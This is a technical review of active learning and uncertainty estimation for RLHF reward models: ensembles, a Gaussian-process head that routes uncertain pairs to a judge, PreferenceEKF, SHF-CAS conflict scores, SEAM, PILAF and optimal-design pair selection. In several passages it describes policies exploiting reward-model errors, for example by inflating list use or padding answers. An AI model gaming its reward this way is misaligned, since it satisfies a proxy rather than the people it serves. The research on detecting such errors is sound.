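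Using different pretraining runs helped but did not solve the problem. When reward models picked the best of many sampled summaries, a single model's choices beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble of five models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run reached 87.3%, and an ensemble of five models from different pretraining runs reached 90%. In a test on helpful dialogue, however, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After training against the ensemble with five pretraining runs, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Far from the training data, all the ensemble members extrapolated in the same direction. The researchers warn that the same may happen with Monte Carlo dropout and with epistemic neural networks, which include the 100 heads used by Asghari and colleagues.

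Most developers can't pretrain a large language model five times. They could instead compare existing reward models built on different pretrained networks. They would first need to put the models' score differences on a common scale, because a 2-point difference in one model may be equivalent to a 0.5-point difference in another.

### Measuring distance from the training pairs

Xu and colleagues instead estimate uncertainty from where the training pairs lie. Their pairwise model has no offset.

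1. The network reads the prompt and both responses as one text. Its last hidden state, h, is a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. A layer with fixed random weights W and b turns h into D = 4,096 features, φ = √(2/D) cos(Wh + b). A trained weighted sum of these features, g, is the predicted difference in reward. The layer approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions grow less certain with distance from its data.
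3. After training, one more pass over the training pairs, with all parameters frozen, builds a matrix Σ from Σ⁻¹ = τI + sum over i of p_i(1 − p_i) φ_i φ_iᵀ. Here φ_i holds the features of training pair i, p_i is the predicted preference for it, I is the identity matrix, and τ is 0.001.
4. For a new pair, the uncertainty is u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ), with λ = 10, and the final score is g/u.

Each training pair adds to Σ⁻¹ in the direction of its own features, so φᵀΣφ is small where training pairs are dense. For example, a new pair might have features of length 1 that point in a direction shared by exactly 50 training pairs. If the model predicts 73% for each of those 50, each adds about 0.2, so φᵀΣφ is about 0.1 and u is 1.41. With 500 training pairs in that direction, u would be 1.05, and with five it would be 3.3. Dividing the predicted lead by u moves the predicted preference towards 50%. At u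 = 1.41, a lead of 2 points shrinks to 1.41, and the predicted preference falls from 88% to 80%.

The distances are informative only if the network does not map very different pairs to nearly the same h. Xu and colleagues discourage this with spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer can stretch its input. They apply it only in the last block, so earlier blocks can still make different pairs nearly indistinguishable.

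If u exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before it gives a verdict. Its verdict counts as a difference of 2 points in favor of the better response, or 0 for a tie. A pair with a small u and a g near zero stays with the reward model, because a judge can add little when the two responses are about equally good. The differences then train the policy directly. The policy writes four responses to each prompt, and the training signal for each response is its average lead over the other three.

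### Uncertainty against random routing

Xu and colleagues trained the model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 human-labelled pairs. Adding the Gaussian-process layer lowered its overall accuracy by less than one point. They then compared two ways of choosing which pairs to send to the judge: by u and at random. RM-Bench measures ranking accuracy as RewardBench does, but on pairs designed to expose a bias towards style. Arena-Hard measures how often the trained policy's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model, as graded by GPT-4.1.

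| Benchmark | Share of pairs judged | No routing | Routing by u | Random routing | Judge on every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 87.3% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 92.3% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 87.3% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 68.0% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 88.1% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 68.0% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 88.1% |
| Arena-Hard | about 18% | 28.1% | 29.8% | 28.5% | – |

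On RewardBench, sending 9.2% of the pairs to the judge closed 38% of the gap between the reward model and the judge. Counting calls slightly overstates the method's advantage, because the judge takes longer on uncertain pairs, but routing by u still reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random routing needed 541 seconds to reach 89.1%. Accuracy on both benchmarks fell as u rose, so u flags pairs the reward model gets wrong as well as unfamiliar ones. The energy score could barely detect the reward model's errors on translated summaries.

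On RM-Bench, the gains were largest in mathematics and code, where the reward model alone was right only 59.5% and 54.2% of the time. With 44.1% of all pairs sent to the judge, routing by u raised accuracy in mathematics to 83.5%, compared with 76.8% for random routing. On the safety questions in RewardBench, random routing did better at the highest number of judge calls, with 91.6% accuracy compared with 90.0% for routing by u. Some of the benefit may therefore come from recognising whole subjects in which the reward model is weak. Sending every mathematics and code question to the judge might give part of the same benefit, and would be a useful comparison.

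The evidence that routing by u produces better policies is weaker. Its 1.3-point lead over random routing on Arena-Hard is smaller than the margin of the 95% confidence intervals, which is roughly two points either side. Routing by u beat random routing at all three thresholds tested. But sending a random 6.4% of the pairs to the judge gave a policy that won only 26.5% of the time, compared with 28.1% with no judge, and a more accurate judge seems unlikely to have done real harm. Differences of a point or two here may be mostly noise.

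The judge's verdicts help train the policy but not the reward model. Xu and colleagues mention retraining the reward model on them as a natural extension that would complete the active learning cycle. Without it, the developer pays for the same kinds of pair in every batch. In the example with 50 training pairs, another 450 labels in the same direction would reduce u from 1.41 to 1.05, below every threshold Xu and colleagues tried, and the router would stop sending such pairs. Retraining would also change h, so the developer would have to rebuild Σ after each round, which would take another pass over the data.

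### A filter that learns from one label at a time

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) proposes PreferenceEKF, a method that updates its uncertainty after every label without revisiting old ones. It adapts the extended Kalman filter, which engineers use to track a moving object from noisy measurements. The filter keeps a best estimate of the object's position and a covariance matrix that describes the likely error. PreferenceEKF estimates the reward model's parameters instead of a position, and treats each preference label as a measurement.

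For a network with a million parameters, that matrix would have a trillion entries. Zhou and Biyik therefore let the parameters θ move in only 200 directions:

θ = Az + θ*.

Here θ* is the result of brief training on eight labelled pairs, the columns of A are the main directions in which the parameters moved during that training, and z is a list of 200 numbers. The filter tracks z alone, with a covariance matrix Σ of 40,000 entries. Random directions worked about as well once there were enough of them. When a label y arrives (1 if the annotator prefers the first option, 0 otherwise) and the model had predicted p, the estimate moves by

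K(y − p), with K = ΣHᵀ / (HΣHᵀ + V),

where V is the assumed noise in the label and H is the gradient of p with respect to z. A surprising label moves the estimate further, and Σ shrinks in the directions that the pair tested. H depends on the difference between the gradients of the two rewards, so any offset cancels here too. To flag pairs, Zhou and Biyik draw 100 reward models from the current estimate and look for pairs on which these are individually confident but contradict one another.

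Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF mainly on 12 simulated control tasks with walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes, and didn't test it on language models. The reward models had only two hidden layers of 64 units and learned from 60 simulated labels after the initial eight. PreferenceEKF ran about five times faster than an ensemble of five networks and predicted held-out preferences better. But choosing pairs by uncertainty instead of at random raised its average score by only 0.01, which could be chance (p = 0.077), compared with 0.12 for the ensemble. With labels from crowd workers, none of the five methods tested gained from choosing pairs. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers' preferences formed several clusters, which the filter's single bell-shaped estimate cannot represent.

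Zhou and Biyik also tried the filter on recordings from real robots and on camera images. For the images, they froze a pretrained image network and applied the filter only to the small head on top. A developer could try the same with a language model, but the filter would not account for errors in the frozen embeddings. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models built on large pretrained networks.

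### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on how much access a developer has to the reward model. A developer who sees only its outputs can compare its score differences with those of other reward models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) mentions another option, which is to ask a language model how confident it is in its own judgement. Neither method requires training, though running the extra models on every pair costs money.

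A developer who can read the embeddings has options that take less compute, such as small heads or a Bayesian linear head. A Bayesian linear head keeps a single set of weights and a covariance matrix, much like the last layer in Xu and colleagues' model. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, computing the uncertainty takes about 17 million multiplications, which is negligible next to a pass through a network with billions of parameters. The uncertainty should be computed on the difference between the two responses' embeddings. The training pairs carry no information about features that both responses share, so the uncertainty of a single response would stay high in those directions no matter how many pairs were labeled.

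*RewardUQ* compared these methods on language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it on one of three datasets. The starting model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian head and the ensemble of small heads both did much better on a starting model already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. On a general-purpose starting model, LoRA ensembles and dropout did better because they adjust the whole network, but they required too much computation for the researchers to test them above four billion parameters. The study did not test any of the methods inside an RLHF loop, so the ranking may change once a policy moves away from the training data.

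Xu and colleagues' model requires full control of training, and the computation it requires grows quickly with the number of responses. It scores each pair in both orders, so four responses to a prompt take 12 passes, compared with four for an ordinary reward model. The 16 responses that Asghari and colleagues sample would take 240 passes, each processing two responses. For more than a handful of responses per prompt, heads on a shared backbone are the more practical way to flag examples.

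A method's data requirements can also rule it out. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compares its own reward model with several forms of conformal prediction, which use held-out labelled examples to set the width of an interval around each prediction. Basic conformal prediction assumes that new examples resemble the held-out ones, which soon stops being true as the policy trains. Some variants correct for this shift, but a developer using the basic form would need to label a fresh random sample of the current policy's outputs in every round before labelling any flagged pairs.

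## Flagging where the policy and the reward model disagree

The detectors described so far need extra reward models, access to embeddings or additional labels. Comparing rewards with the policy's own log-probabilities takes fewer resources. A response's log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the policy would write exactly that text. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) send the oracle the prompts on which log-probabilities and rewards conflict most. They call this method Selective Human-in-the-loop Feedback via Conflict-Aware Sampling (SHF-CAS).

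Liu, Khajavi and colleagues assume that a capable policy tends to give good responses a higher probability than bad ones. If the reward model gives a high score to a response that such a policy would almost never write, one of the two is probably wrong. One model may have learned something the other has not, or neither may have learned enough about the subject. They argue that conflicts often occur for the second reason, and that training is especially likely to go wrong in those cases.

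When the two conflict, a label is most useful if the reward model is wrong, because the label corrects it. If the reward model is right and the policy is wrong, the label adds little, because training against the existing reward would have corrected the policy anyway. They can also conflict when neither is wrong. Log-probability measures how typical a response is for the policy, and the best answer to a question is often not the most typical one, which is a large part of why developers use RLHF. In one of the safety experiments described below, a gold reward model ranked a trained policy's responses almost independently of their log-probabilities, so even a reward model that matched the gold model exactly would have conflicted with that policy on many prompts.

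### Two measures of conflict

Rewards and log-probabilities are on different scales, so the method standardises both. The policy writes N responses to a prompt x. For each response y, the Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score (PACS) is

PACS(x, y) = | (r(x, y) − μ_r) / σ_r − (log π(y | x) − μ_π) / σ_π |,

where μ_r and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the N rewards, and μ_π and σ_π are those of the N log-probabilities.

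The second measure covers the whole prompt. It takes every possible pair of the N responses and counts the pairs that reward and log-probability put in the same order (C) and in opposite orders (D):

rank agreement = (C − D) / (N(N − 1)/2).

This measure is a correlation, although Liu, Khajavi and colleagues call it the Kendall-Tau distance. It is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, so a lower value means more conflict.

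Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn, and the policy writes four responses. The reward model has learned little about first aid.

| Response | Reward | Log-probability | Standardised reward | Standardised log-probability | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put butter on it | 4 | −55 | 1.26 | −0.63 | 1.90 |
| Hold ice against it | 3 | −65 | 0.63 | −1.26 | 1.90 |
| Leave it alone | 1 | −35 | −0.63 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
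| Cool it under running water | 0 | −25 | −1.26 | 1.26 | 2.53 |

The mean PACS is 1.90. Reward and log-probability agree on the order of only one of the six pairs, butter and ice, so the rank agreement is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67.

The mean PACS can change while the rank agreement stays the same. If the log-probabilities were −65, −35, −55 and −25 from top to bottom, the rank agreement would still be −0.67, but the mean PACS would be only 1.26. The two measures are still closely related. If ρ is the ordinary correlation between the N rewards and log-probabilities, the squared difference between their standardised values averages at most 2(1 − ρ). The mean PACS therefore cannot exceed √(2(1 − ρ)), which is never more than 2. A prompt with a mean PACS of 1.6, for example, must have a correlation of −0.28 or lower.

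### From conflict scores to labels

SHF-CAS applies the measures in this order.

1. The policy writes N responses to every prompt in the training set.
2. The method keeps a prompt only if its rank agreement is below a threshold τ.
3. It flags the prompt if its mean PACS is also above a threshold δ, and adds all N responses to the conflict set.
4. If the set holds more responses than the remaining label budget, it keeps those from the prompts with the highest mean PACS.
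5. The oracle labels the set, the reward model trains on the labels, and the policy trains against the updated reward model on the full set of prompts.
6. The loop repeats until the budget runs out or no prompt passes both thresholds.

With τ at 0 and δ at 1.6, the burn prompt passes and all four responses go to the oracle. The water response has the highest PACS because the reward model underrates it, and the butter response also has a high PACS because the reward model overrates it. The energy score would rank a pair with a high reward as familiar, whereas PACS can flag both kinds of error.

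The budget rule makes it hard to spread labels over several rounds. A budget of 1,000 responses covers 125 prompts with eight responses each. If the first round flags more than 125 prompts, it uses the whole budget and the loop ends. A developer who wants several rounds needs a separate cap for each.

Averaging PACS over the prompt can hide the response that matters most. Suppose seven of eight responses have the same reward and log-probability, while the eighth has a much higher reward and a much lower log-probability. However large these gaps are, the eighth response has a PACS of 5.29, the other seven have 0.76 each, and the mean is 1.32. None of the thresholds used in the safety experiments would flag this prompt, even though reinforcement learning could eventually find the eighth response and make it common. Ranking single responses by standardised reward minus standardised log-probability,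 without the absolute value, would put that response first.

Standardising within a prompt also hides how much the responses differ. Rewards of 2.04, 2.03, 2.01 and 2.00 standardise to the same values as the 4, 3, 1 and 0 in the table. The method can therefore flag near-identical answers, like the two about gold hoarding. Requiring a minimum spread of rewards would remove many of these.

Small samples also cause false flags. Two unrelated rankings of eight responses have a rank agreement of −0.43 or lower about 9% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 900 such prompts in a pool of 10,000. With 32 responses per prompt, it would produce about three. But the oracle labels every response to a flagged prompt, so each flag would require four times as many labels unless the developer sent only some of the 32 responses.

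### Results on safety and helpfulness

Liu, Khajavi and colleagues tested the method on a policy with 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model with one billion, both from the Pythia family of open language models. For the safety task they used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human safety judgements covering 19 categories of harm. They trained the policy on seven categories and the reward model on eight, with one category in common and at least four used for neither. For helpfulness they trained each model on 30% of a dataset of conversations from the AI company Anthropic, with a 10% overlap in prompts.

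The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt. The oracle was either a gold reward model or GPT-4o, and the gold model also graded the final policies on test prompts. The random baseline used as many pairs as the method selected at the same threshold. The table gives average gold rewards, where lower is better for safety and higher is better for helpfulness.

| Task | δ | Random, gold labels | SHF-CAS, gold labels | Random, GPT-4o labels | SHF-CAS, GPT-4o labels |
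|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1.4 | 2.27 | 1.59 | 2.04 | 1.31 |
| Safety | 1.5 | 2.29 | 1.60 | 1.89 | 1.21 |
| Safety | 1.6 | −0.64 | −2.90 | −1.46 | −3.53 |
| Helpfulness | 1.0 | 0.22 | 2.33 | 0.24 | 2.35 |
| Helpfulness | 1.2 | 0.51 | 2.31 | 0.56 | 2.18 |
| Helpfulness | 1.5 | 1.03 | 3.36 | 1.06 | 3.31 |

Ordinary PPO trained against the original reward model scored 3.92 on safety and −2.32 on helpfulness. Statistical rejection sampling (RSO), which samples responses and filters them by the original reward, scored 2.84 and −1.02.

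SHF-CAS beat the random baseline in all 12 comparisons. In half of them, the gold model both supplied the labels and graded the results, which favours any method that uses its labels over plain PPO. This does not explain the lead over the random baseline, which had the same labeller. On safety, GPT-4o's labels led to higher grades than the gold model's own labels in all six pairings. These comparisons do not measure how closely either model matches human judgement.

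The effect of the threshold δ is harder to interpret. Raising it flags fewer prompts, yet the policies improved with both conflict selection and the random baseline. The baseline also received fewer labels, and its pairs were chosen without regard to conflict, but it showed between 65% and 85% of the improvement from the lowest threshold to the highest. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that the strongest conflicts are the most valuable to label, but only the difference between the two methods can be evidence for conflict selection. On safety, that difference was about 0.7 at the two lower thresholds and just over 2 at the highest. On helpfulness, it ranged from 1.6 to 2.3, with no steady trend.

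Either something besides the choice of labels changed with the threshold, or the results vary a good deal between training runs. The amount of policy training may have changed. The paper describes the baseline as training its policy on the randomly chosen pairs, and SHF-CAS as training its policy on the full set of prompts. If that description is literally accurate, a higher threshold gives the baseline less reinforcement learning as well as fewer labels, so the two methods differ in more than which responses the oracle labeled.

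The conflict measures after training are also puzzling. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues computed both measures between each trained policy and the gold model. Plain PPO on safety had a PACS of 1.11 and a rank agreement of 0.042, close to what two unrelated scores would give. With SHF-CAS at δ = 1.4 and gold labels, PACS was 0.0003 and rank agreement 0.0019. Standardised scores that match so closely should give a rank agreement near 1. Both numbers would be close to zero, though, if the policy wrote virtually the same response all eight times. If so, part of the jump at δ = 1.6 may have come from training that left the policy less repetitive.

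The gold rewards are better evidence than PACS and rank agreement. On helpfulness, plain PPO had a PACS of 1.85 and a rank agreement of 0.27. The formulas above cannot produce that combination from eight responses per prompt, so the evaluation presumably standardised the scores differently. According to the paper's text, rank agreement on safety falls slightly as δ rises, but the paper's table shows an increase from 0.0019 to 0.34 with gold labels.

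All these results come from a single round with no limit on labels, so they do not show how the method would use a fixed number of labels. The researchers also ran PPO, RSO and SHF-CAS for up to three rounds, but did not include the random baseline in that comparison. Wolf and colleagues found that repeated labelling can reduce overoptimisation without any selection, so a gain over several rounds would not by itself be evidence for conflict selection.

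The experiment also suits the method because the policy is almost seven times the size of the reward model, which Liu, Khajavi and colleagues deliberately trained on limited data. When the two conflict, it is reasonable to suspect an error in the reward model. Many developers use a reward model at least as large as the policy, and in that case a conflict would be weaker evidence of such an error.

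### Long answers have low log-probabilities

A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or word fragments). Each term is negative, so longer responses tend to have lower totals. PACS does not correct for this.

In the padding example, the reward model gives 0.02 points per word. If the log-probability falls by 1.5 per word, reward and log-probability rank responses of different lengths in exactly opposite orders. Four ordinary answers of 110, 140, 170 and 200 words have a rank agreement of −1 and a mean PACS of 1.79, although the reward model usually ranks answers of this length correctly. Replacing the longest with the padded 400-word answer lowers the mean PACS to 1.70, so the method flags the padded answer but ranks its prompt below the one without padding.

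SHF-CAS would miss the opposite bias, where the reward model penalises length, because reward and log-probability then agree and the prompt never reaches the oracle. Several of the five reward models tested in *One Bias After Another* had this bias, and could rank concise wrong answers above wordy correct ones. SHF-CAS would tend to send the oracle too few prompts for such models, and too many for a reward model that favours length.

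Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show how a shared dependence on length can be mistaken for a useful signal. They tested eight ways of estimating whether a language model's answer is wrong, using seven measures of correctness. When correctness meant overlap with the words of a reference answer, using the response's length as the estimate was competitive with real methods. When a language model judged correctness, its judgments agreed better with human annotators, and length came last. SHF-CAS could be checked in a similar way by flagging prompts using only the correlation between reward and length, then measuring how much of the advantage over random selection remained.

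Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes the automatic penalty on length, but it can hide padding, because repeated text is usually easy for a language model to predict. Suppose the second half of the padded answer averages −0.5 per word because it restates the first. The whole answer then averages −1.0 per word, compared with −1.5 for the others. It would have both the highest reward and the highest average log-probability, so the policy and the reward model would no longer disagree about it and it would not be flagged.

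### Errors that both models share

If the reward model overrates a response that the policy already tends to write, the two models don't disagree, so the error isn't flagged. Such errors may be common because the two models are often pretrained on the same text, as both Pythia models were. In *Helping or Herding?*, reward models from a single pretraining run tended to overrate the same outputs, and a policy from that run could easily tend to write similar ones.

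*One Bias After Another* describes two reward-model biases that the policy could share. The five reward models' scores varied with how closely a response resembled the writing style of particular language models. If the reward model favours the policy's own style, reward and log-probability will agree for reasons unrelated to quality. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with an admission of uncertainty. A policy that rarely admits uncertainty would also give the direct version a higher probability, so SHF-CAS would be unlikely to flag the bias.

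Training the policy against the reward model makes the two agree more. The best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β), which adds r/β to its log-probability, minus a constant for the prompt. With β at 0.05, the butter response's four points of reward add 80 to its log-probability, while the water response gains nothing. The four log-probabilities become 25, −5, −15 and −25, minus the constant. The policy now ranks the responses exactly as the reward model does. Rank agreement rises from −0.67 to 1 and the mean PACS falls from 1.90 to 0.32, but the reward model is as wrong as before. Real training moves towards this optimum without reaching it.

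SHF-CAS is weakest after its first round. In the first round, it compares the reward model with a policy that has not yet trained against it. In every later round, it compares the updated reward model with a policy that has just been trained against it, so any error that the first batch of labels missed is likely to be in both. The loop also stops when it finds no more conflicts, which can happen because the reward model has improved or because the policy has learned the reward model's errors.

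Developers could avoid much of this by measuring conflict in every round against the log-probabilities of the starting policy, which they already keep a copy of to compute the KL penalty. The current policy would still write the responses, but training could not change the log-probabilities used to flag them. This method would still miss errors that the starting policy shared with the reward model.

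### Starting from responses known to be worse

An earlier measure can find some of those shared errors. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) collected answers to 1,000 instructions from two policies of different quality and asked people which answer in each pair was better. Their best reward model did well on a standard preference test but disagreed with the people on about 40% of the pairs. The disagreement rate barely changed when they used a base model with 70 billion parameters instead of seven billion.

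Lu and colleagues' measure, SEAM, starts with a trusted answer to each instruction and a set of responses that should be worse. For each worse response, it multiplies how far the reward model scores the response above the trusted answer by how likely the policy is to write it. In their calculations, Lu and colleagues divide the log-probability by length. The total is large when the policy is likely to write responses that the reward model overrates. PACS would register no conflict on such a response if both its reward and its log-probability were high.

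The experiments compared three sources of worse responses: GPT-4, real answers to similar but different questions, and automated attacks that alter words until the reward model errs. GPT-4's responses worked best and the attacks worst. The attacks reliably caused errors, but on text that the policy would hardly ever write, with length-adjusted log-probabilities below −9, compared with about −2 and −3 for the other two sources. Errors on text that the policy is unlikely to write are a poor guide to where training will go wrong.

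Lu and colleagues used SEAM to filter and add to training data, not to choose what to label. When they removed the 20% of instructions with the worst scores, the trained policy improved, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference. In another experiment, they generated extra training examples for both models from the worst 20%. This helped more than using a random 20%, and about as much as using every instruction. The experiments used a fixed set of instructions, and the researchers suggest recomputing the scores at the start of each cycle if the models keep changing. A developer could instead send the flagged instructions to an oracle, but SEAM needs a trusted answer to every instruction before it can flag any of them. For new prompts, getting those answers may cost more than the comparisons SEAM is meant to save.

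## Choosing which response pairs to send for labels

A flag usually marks a prompt or a single response, but the oracle compares two responses, so a developer has to choose which pairs to send. Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 possible pairs, and 10,000 such prompts make 1.2 million. The label budget might cover 1,000 of them. What the reward model can learn from those labels depends on which models wrote the responses and on the rule for picking pairs.

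### Where the responses come from

The obvious source of response pairs is the current policy, because labels on its responses help correct the reward model's errors on the kind of text it will score next. But responses from one policy tend to be similar, and labelers can't favor an answer that the policy never writes.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, tried this source with a very small budget. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, an open language model, on about 3,000 example conversations and used it to generate four responses to each of 16,800 prompts. A GPT model scored a small share of these responses from 0 to 5. A second copy of Llama-2 was trained to predict those scores and rated the remaining responses. The best- and worst-rated responses to each prompt became a DPO pair. With 1,700 GPT scores on randomly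 chosen responses, the policy gained 1.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, and 1.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Making the pairs directly from the GPT scores gained less than 0.1 points. The researchers also tried getting GPT scores for the example conversations, but people had written most of these well, and only 200 of the 3,000 fitted into a training set balanced between high and low scores.

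A developer can widen the pool by pairing the current policy's responses with those of an earlier version or of different models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected responses from 30 open-weight models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, and found that variety among the models mattered more than their strength. With all 30 models and one of the paper's selection rules, a policy trained on the resulting pairs gained an average of 0.112 over four benchmarks scored from 0 to 1. The gain fell to 0.017 with only the 15 largest models, probably because their answers differed too little in quality. It was 0.073 with the 15 smallest models and 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest combined.

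A pool of responses from other models can include better answers than the policy's own, but it may contain no examples of the policy's flaws. For example, if the policy pads its answers to 400 words and no other model does, labels from the pool won't correct the reward model's error about padding.

### Sampling pairs with PILAF

A mixture of policies can also correct a mismatch in preference training. With ordinary sampling, DPO moves a policy in a different direction from the one that would most increase the true human reward minus the usual KL penalty (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025, *PILAF*).

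For a pair of responses, let Δ be the lead that the policy implies for the first one, which in DPO is β times the difference between their log-ratios, and let Δ* be its true lead. On average, DPO's step on the pair is proportional to σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ), whereas a step that improves the true objective is proportional to Δ* − Δ. When the two leads are close,

σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ) ≈ σ′(Δ)(Δ* − Δ),

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. The slope is 0.25 at a lead of 0 and 0.045 at a lead of 3, so DPO gives a pair with a clear predicted winner less than a fifth of the weight it gives a near-tie. Sampling can cancel this factor if each pair turns up in proportion to

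1/σ′(Δ) = 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ).

The 2 corresponds to pairs in which both responses come from the current policy. The exponentials correspond to pairs with one response from an optimistic variant of the policy, which multiplies its probabilities by e^r, and one from a pessimistic variant, which multiplies them by e^(−r). Here r is the implied reward. PILAF draws half of its pairs each way. The exact shares depend on the prompt, but half is a good approximation when β is small.

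For each token of an optimistic response, PILAF takes the policy's logits and adds β times their difference from the reference policy's logits. For a pessimistic response, it subtracts the same amount. Feng and colleagues set β to 0.1, so the optimistic variant moves 10% further from the reference than training has, and the pessimistic variant moves 10% of the way back. Running both networks raises the average computation per pair from the equivalent of two generations to three. In the first round, the policy still matches the reference, so both variants are identical to the policy and PILAF has no effect.

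The test used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, with a reward model supplying the labels in place of people. In the second round of DPO, PILAF's policy ended with a reward of −9.80 and a KL divergence of 25.0 from the reference policy, compared with −10.16 and 35.2 for ordinary sampling. PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. When labels arrived at every training step, the two rewards were nearly equal (−4.88 and −4.96), but PILAF's policy again stayed closer to the reference, with a KL divergence of 15.4 compared with 21.5. The same reward model also graded the final policies, so it is unclear how much people would notice the difference.

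PILAF changes which responses the policy generates, and a developer can still apply a selection rule to the resulting pairs. Feng and colleagues also derive how much information a label on a pair provides. This amount is the product of two factors. One is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the annotator prefers the first response, and it is largest for near-ties. The other grows with the difference between the gradients of the two rewards, and it is zero for identical responses. The two answers about gold hoarding are nearly tied, but a label on them would provide very little information because their gradients are nearly the same.

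### Comparing selection rules on one prompt

Suppose the policy writes four responses to the question about treating a minor burn. An ensemble of reward models scores each response, which gives a mean reward and a standard deviation across the models. Each response's interval extends two standard deviations either side of its mean.

| Response | Mean | Spread | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Cool it under running water for 20 minutes, then cover it | 3.0 | 0.25 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
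| B: Hold it under the cold tap for a while | 2.6 | 0.25 | 2.1 to 3.1 |
| C: Wrap it in cling film | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 to 3.0 |
| D: A few words of advice, then unrelated text | −1.4 | 1.4 | −4.2 to 1.4 |

For each pair, the gap is the difference between the two means, and the margin is the sum of the two half-intervals. Adding the half-intervals ignores any correlation between the rewards, but it keeps the arithmetic simple, and Melikidze and colleagues build their bounds the same way.

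| Pair | Gap | Margin | Range of predicted preference | Margin minus gap | Largest plausible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 35% to 80% | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| A, C | 1.2 | 1.7 | 38% to 95% | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| A, D | 4.4 | 3.3 | 75% to over 99% | −1.1 | 7.7 |
| B, C | 0.8 | 1.7 | 29% to 92% | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| B, D | 4.0 | 3.3 | 67% to over 99% | −0.7 | 7.3 |
| C, D | 3.2 | 4.0 | 31% to over 99% | 0.8 | 7.2 |

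InfoMax chooses pairs only by uncertainty, so it sends the pair with the widest range of predicted preference for labeling. Here that pair is C and D, and the label would mostly help determine how bad the garbled response is.

*CoAct* (2026) describes some simpler rules. One picks prompts for which the policy's output has high entropy, meaning that the policy spreads its probability over many different responses. Another picks the pairs with the least certain predicted preference. On the burn prompt, this second rule would send A and B, which are two versions of the same advice. A developer can also apply the entropy rule first and then the second rule, which avoids generating pairs for prompts with low entropy.

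### Optimal design

The statistical theory of optimal design chooses measurements for the information they will provide. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, and let z be the difference between the features of two responses. The labelled pairs then provide the information matrix

H = sum of p(1 − p) z zᵀ,

and the squared uncertainty about a new pair is proportional to zᵀH⁻¹z, much as in Xu and colleagues' model. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of H, which shrinks the total volume of uncertainty about the weights. A G-optimal design makes the largest uncertainty about any pair as small as possible.

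Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that these criteria consider the width of the margin but not where the interval lies. If the whole interval for a pair is above zero, it is already clear which response is better, however wide the interval is. Their greedy rule therefore picks the pair with the largest margin minus gap. On the burn prompt, a rule based on the margin alone would pick C and D, but theirs picks B and C, because it is less clear whether the cling film is better than the cold tap.

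Zhao and Jun illustrate the saving with an example in which the kinds of pair are unrelated and all but one have a gap of 1. If there are 100 kinds and the last has a gap of 0.1, a G-optimal method keeps labelling every kind until it has settled the hardest, which takes on the order of 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels. The greedy rule stops labelling each kind once its winner is clear, so it needs on the order of 100 + 1/0.1² = 200 labels, leaving aside constants and logarithms.

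They also prove a more general guarantee, for a second algorithm that plans its labels in stages. Earlier guarantees covered the worst case, whereas this one depends on the actual gaps. Its leading term is

ρ = min over designs of max over pairs of zᵀH⁻¹z / gap²,

where H is the information per label under the design and the gap is the true one. This term is within a constant factor of a lower bound that applies to any method, and the factor is about 2.8 if no true gap exceeds 3. The proof assumes that the features are fixed, that the reward is exactly a weighted sum of them and that there are no ties. It also needs labels whose selection did not depend on earlier answers, so the algorithm ends by collecting labels for all its chosen pairs again. A developer paying a doctor for each label would not welcome that.

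The greedy rule doesn't need the second set of labels. Zhao and Jun tested it on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, training only a linear head on a frozen language model, in batches of 50 labels. Over 50 runs, it predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five other methods, including random selection. D-optimal selection did well at first but then stalled. Choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps improved slowly at first and caught up later. Zhao and Jun also used the trained heads to pick the best of eight responses to new prompts. Two larger reward models favoured the greedy rule's picks over those of every other method, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. They did not train a policy or determine how these gains in the reward model would affect one.

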